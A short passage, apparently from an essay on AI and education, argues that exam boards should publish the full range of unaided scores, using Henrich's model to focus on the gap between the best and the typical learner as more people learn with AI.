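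These figures would describe what AI models offer, not what people learn. Exam boards and professional bodies could help measure learning by publishing the full range of unaided scores instead of just the average. In Henrich's model, the most informative measure would be the gap between the best learners and the typical one, including whether it shrinks as more of them learn with AI.
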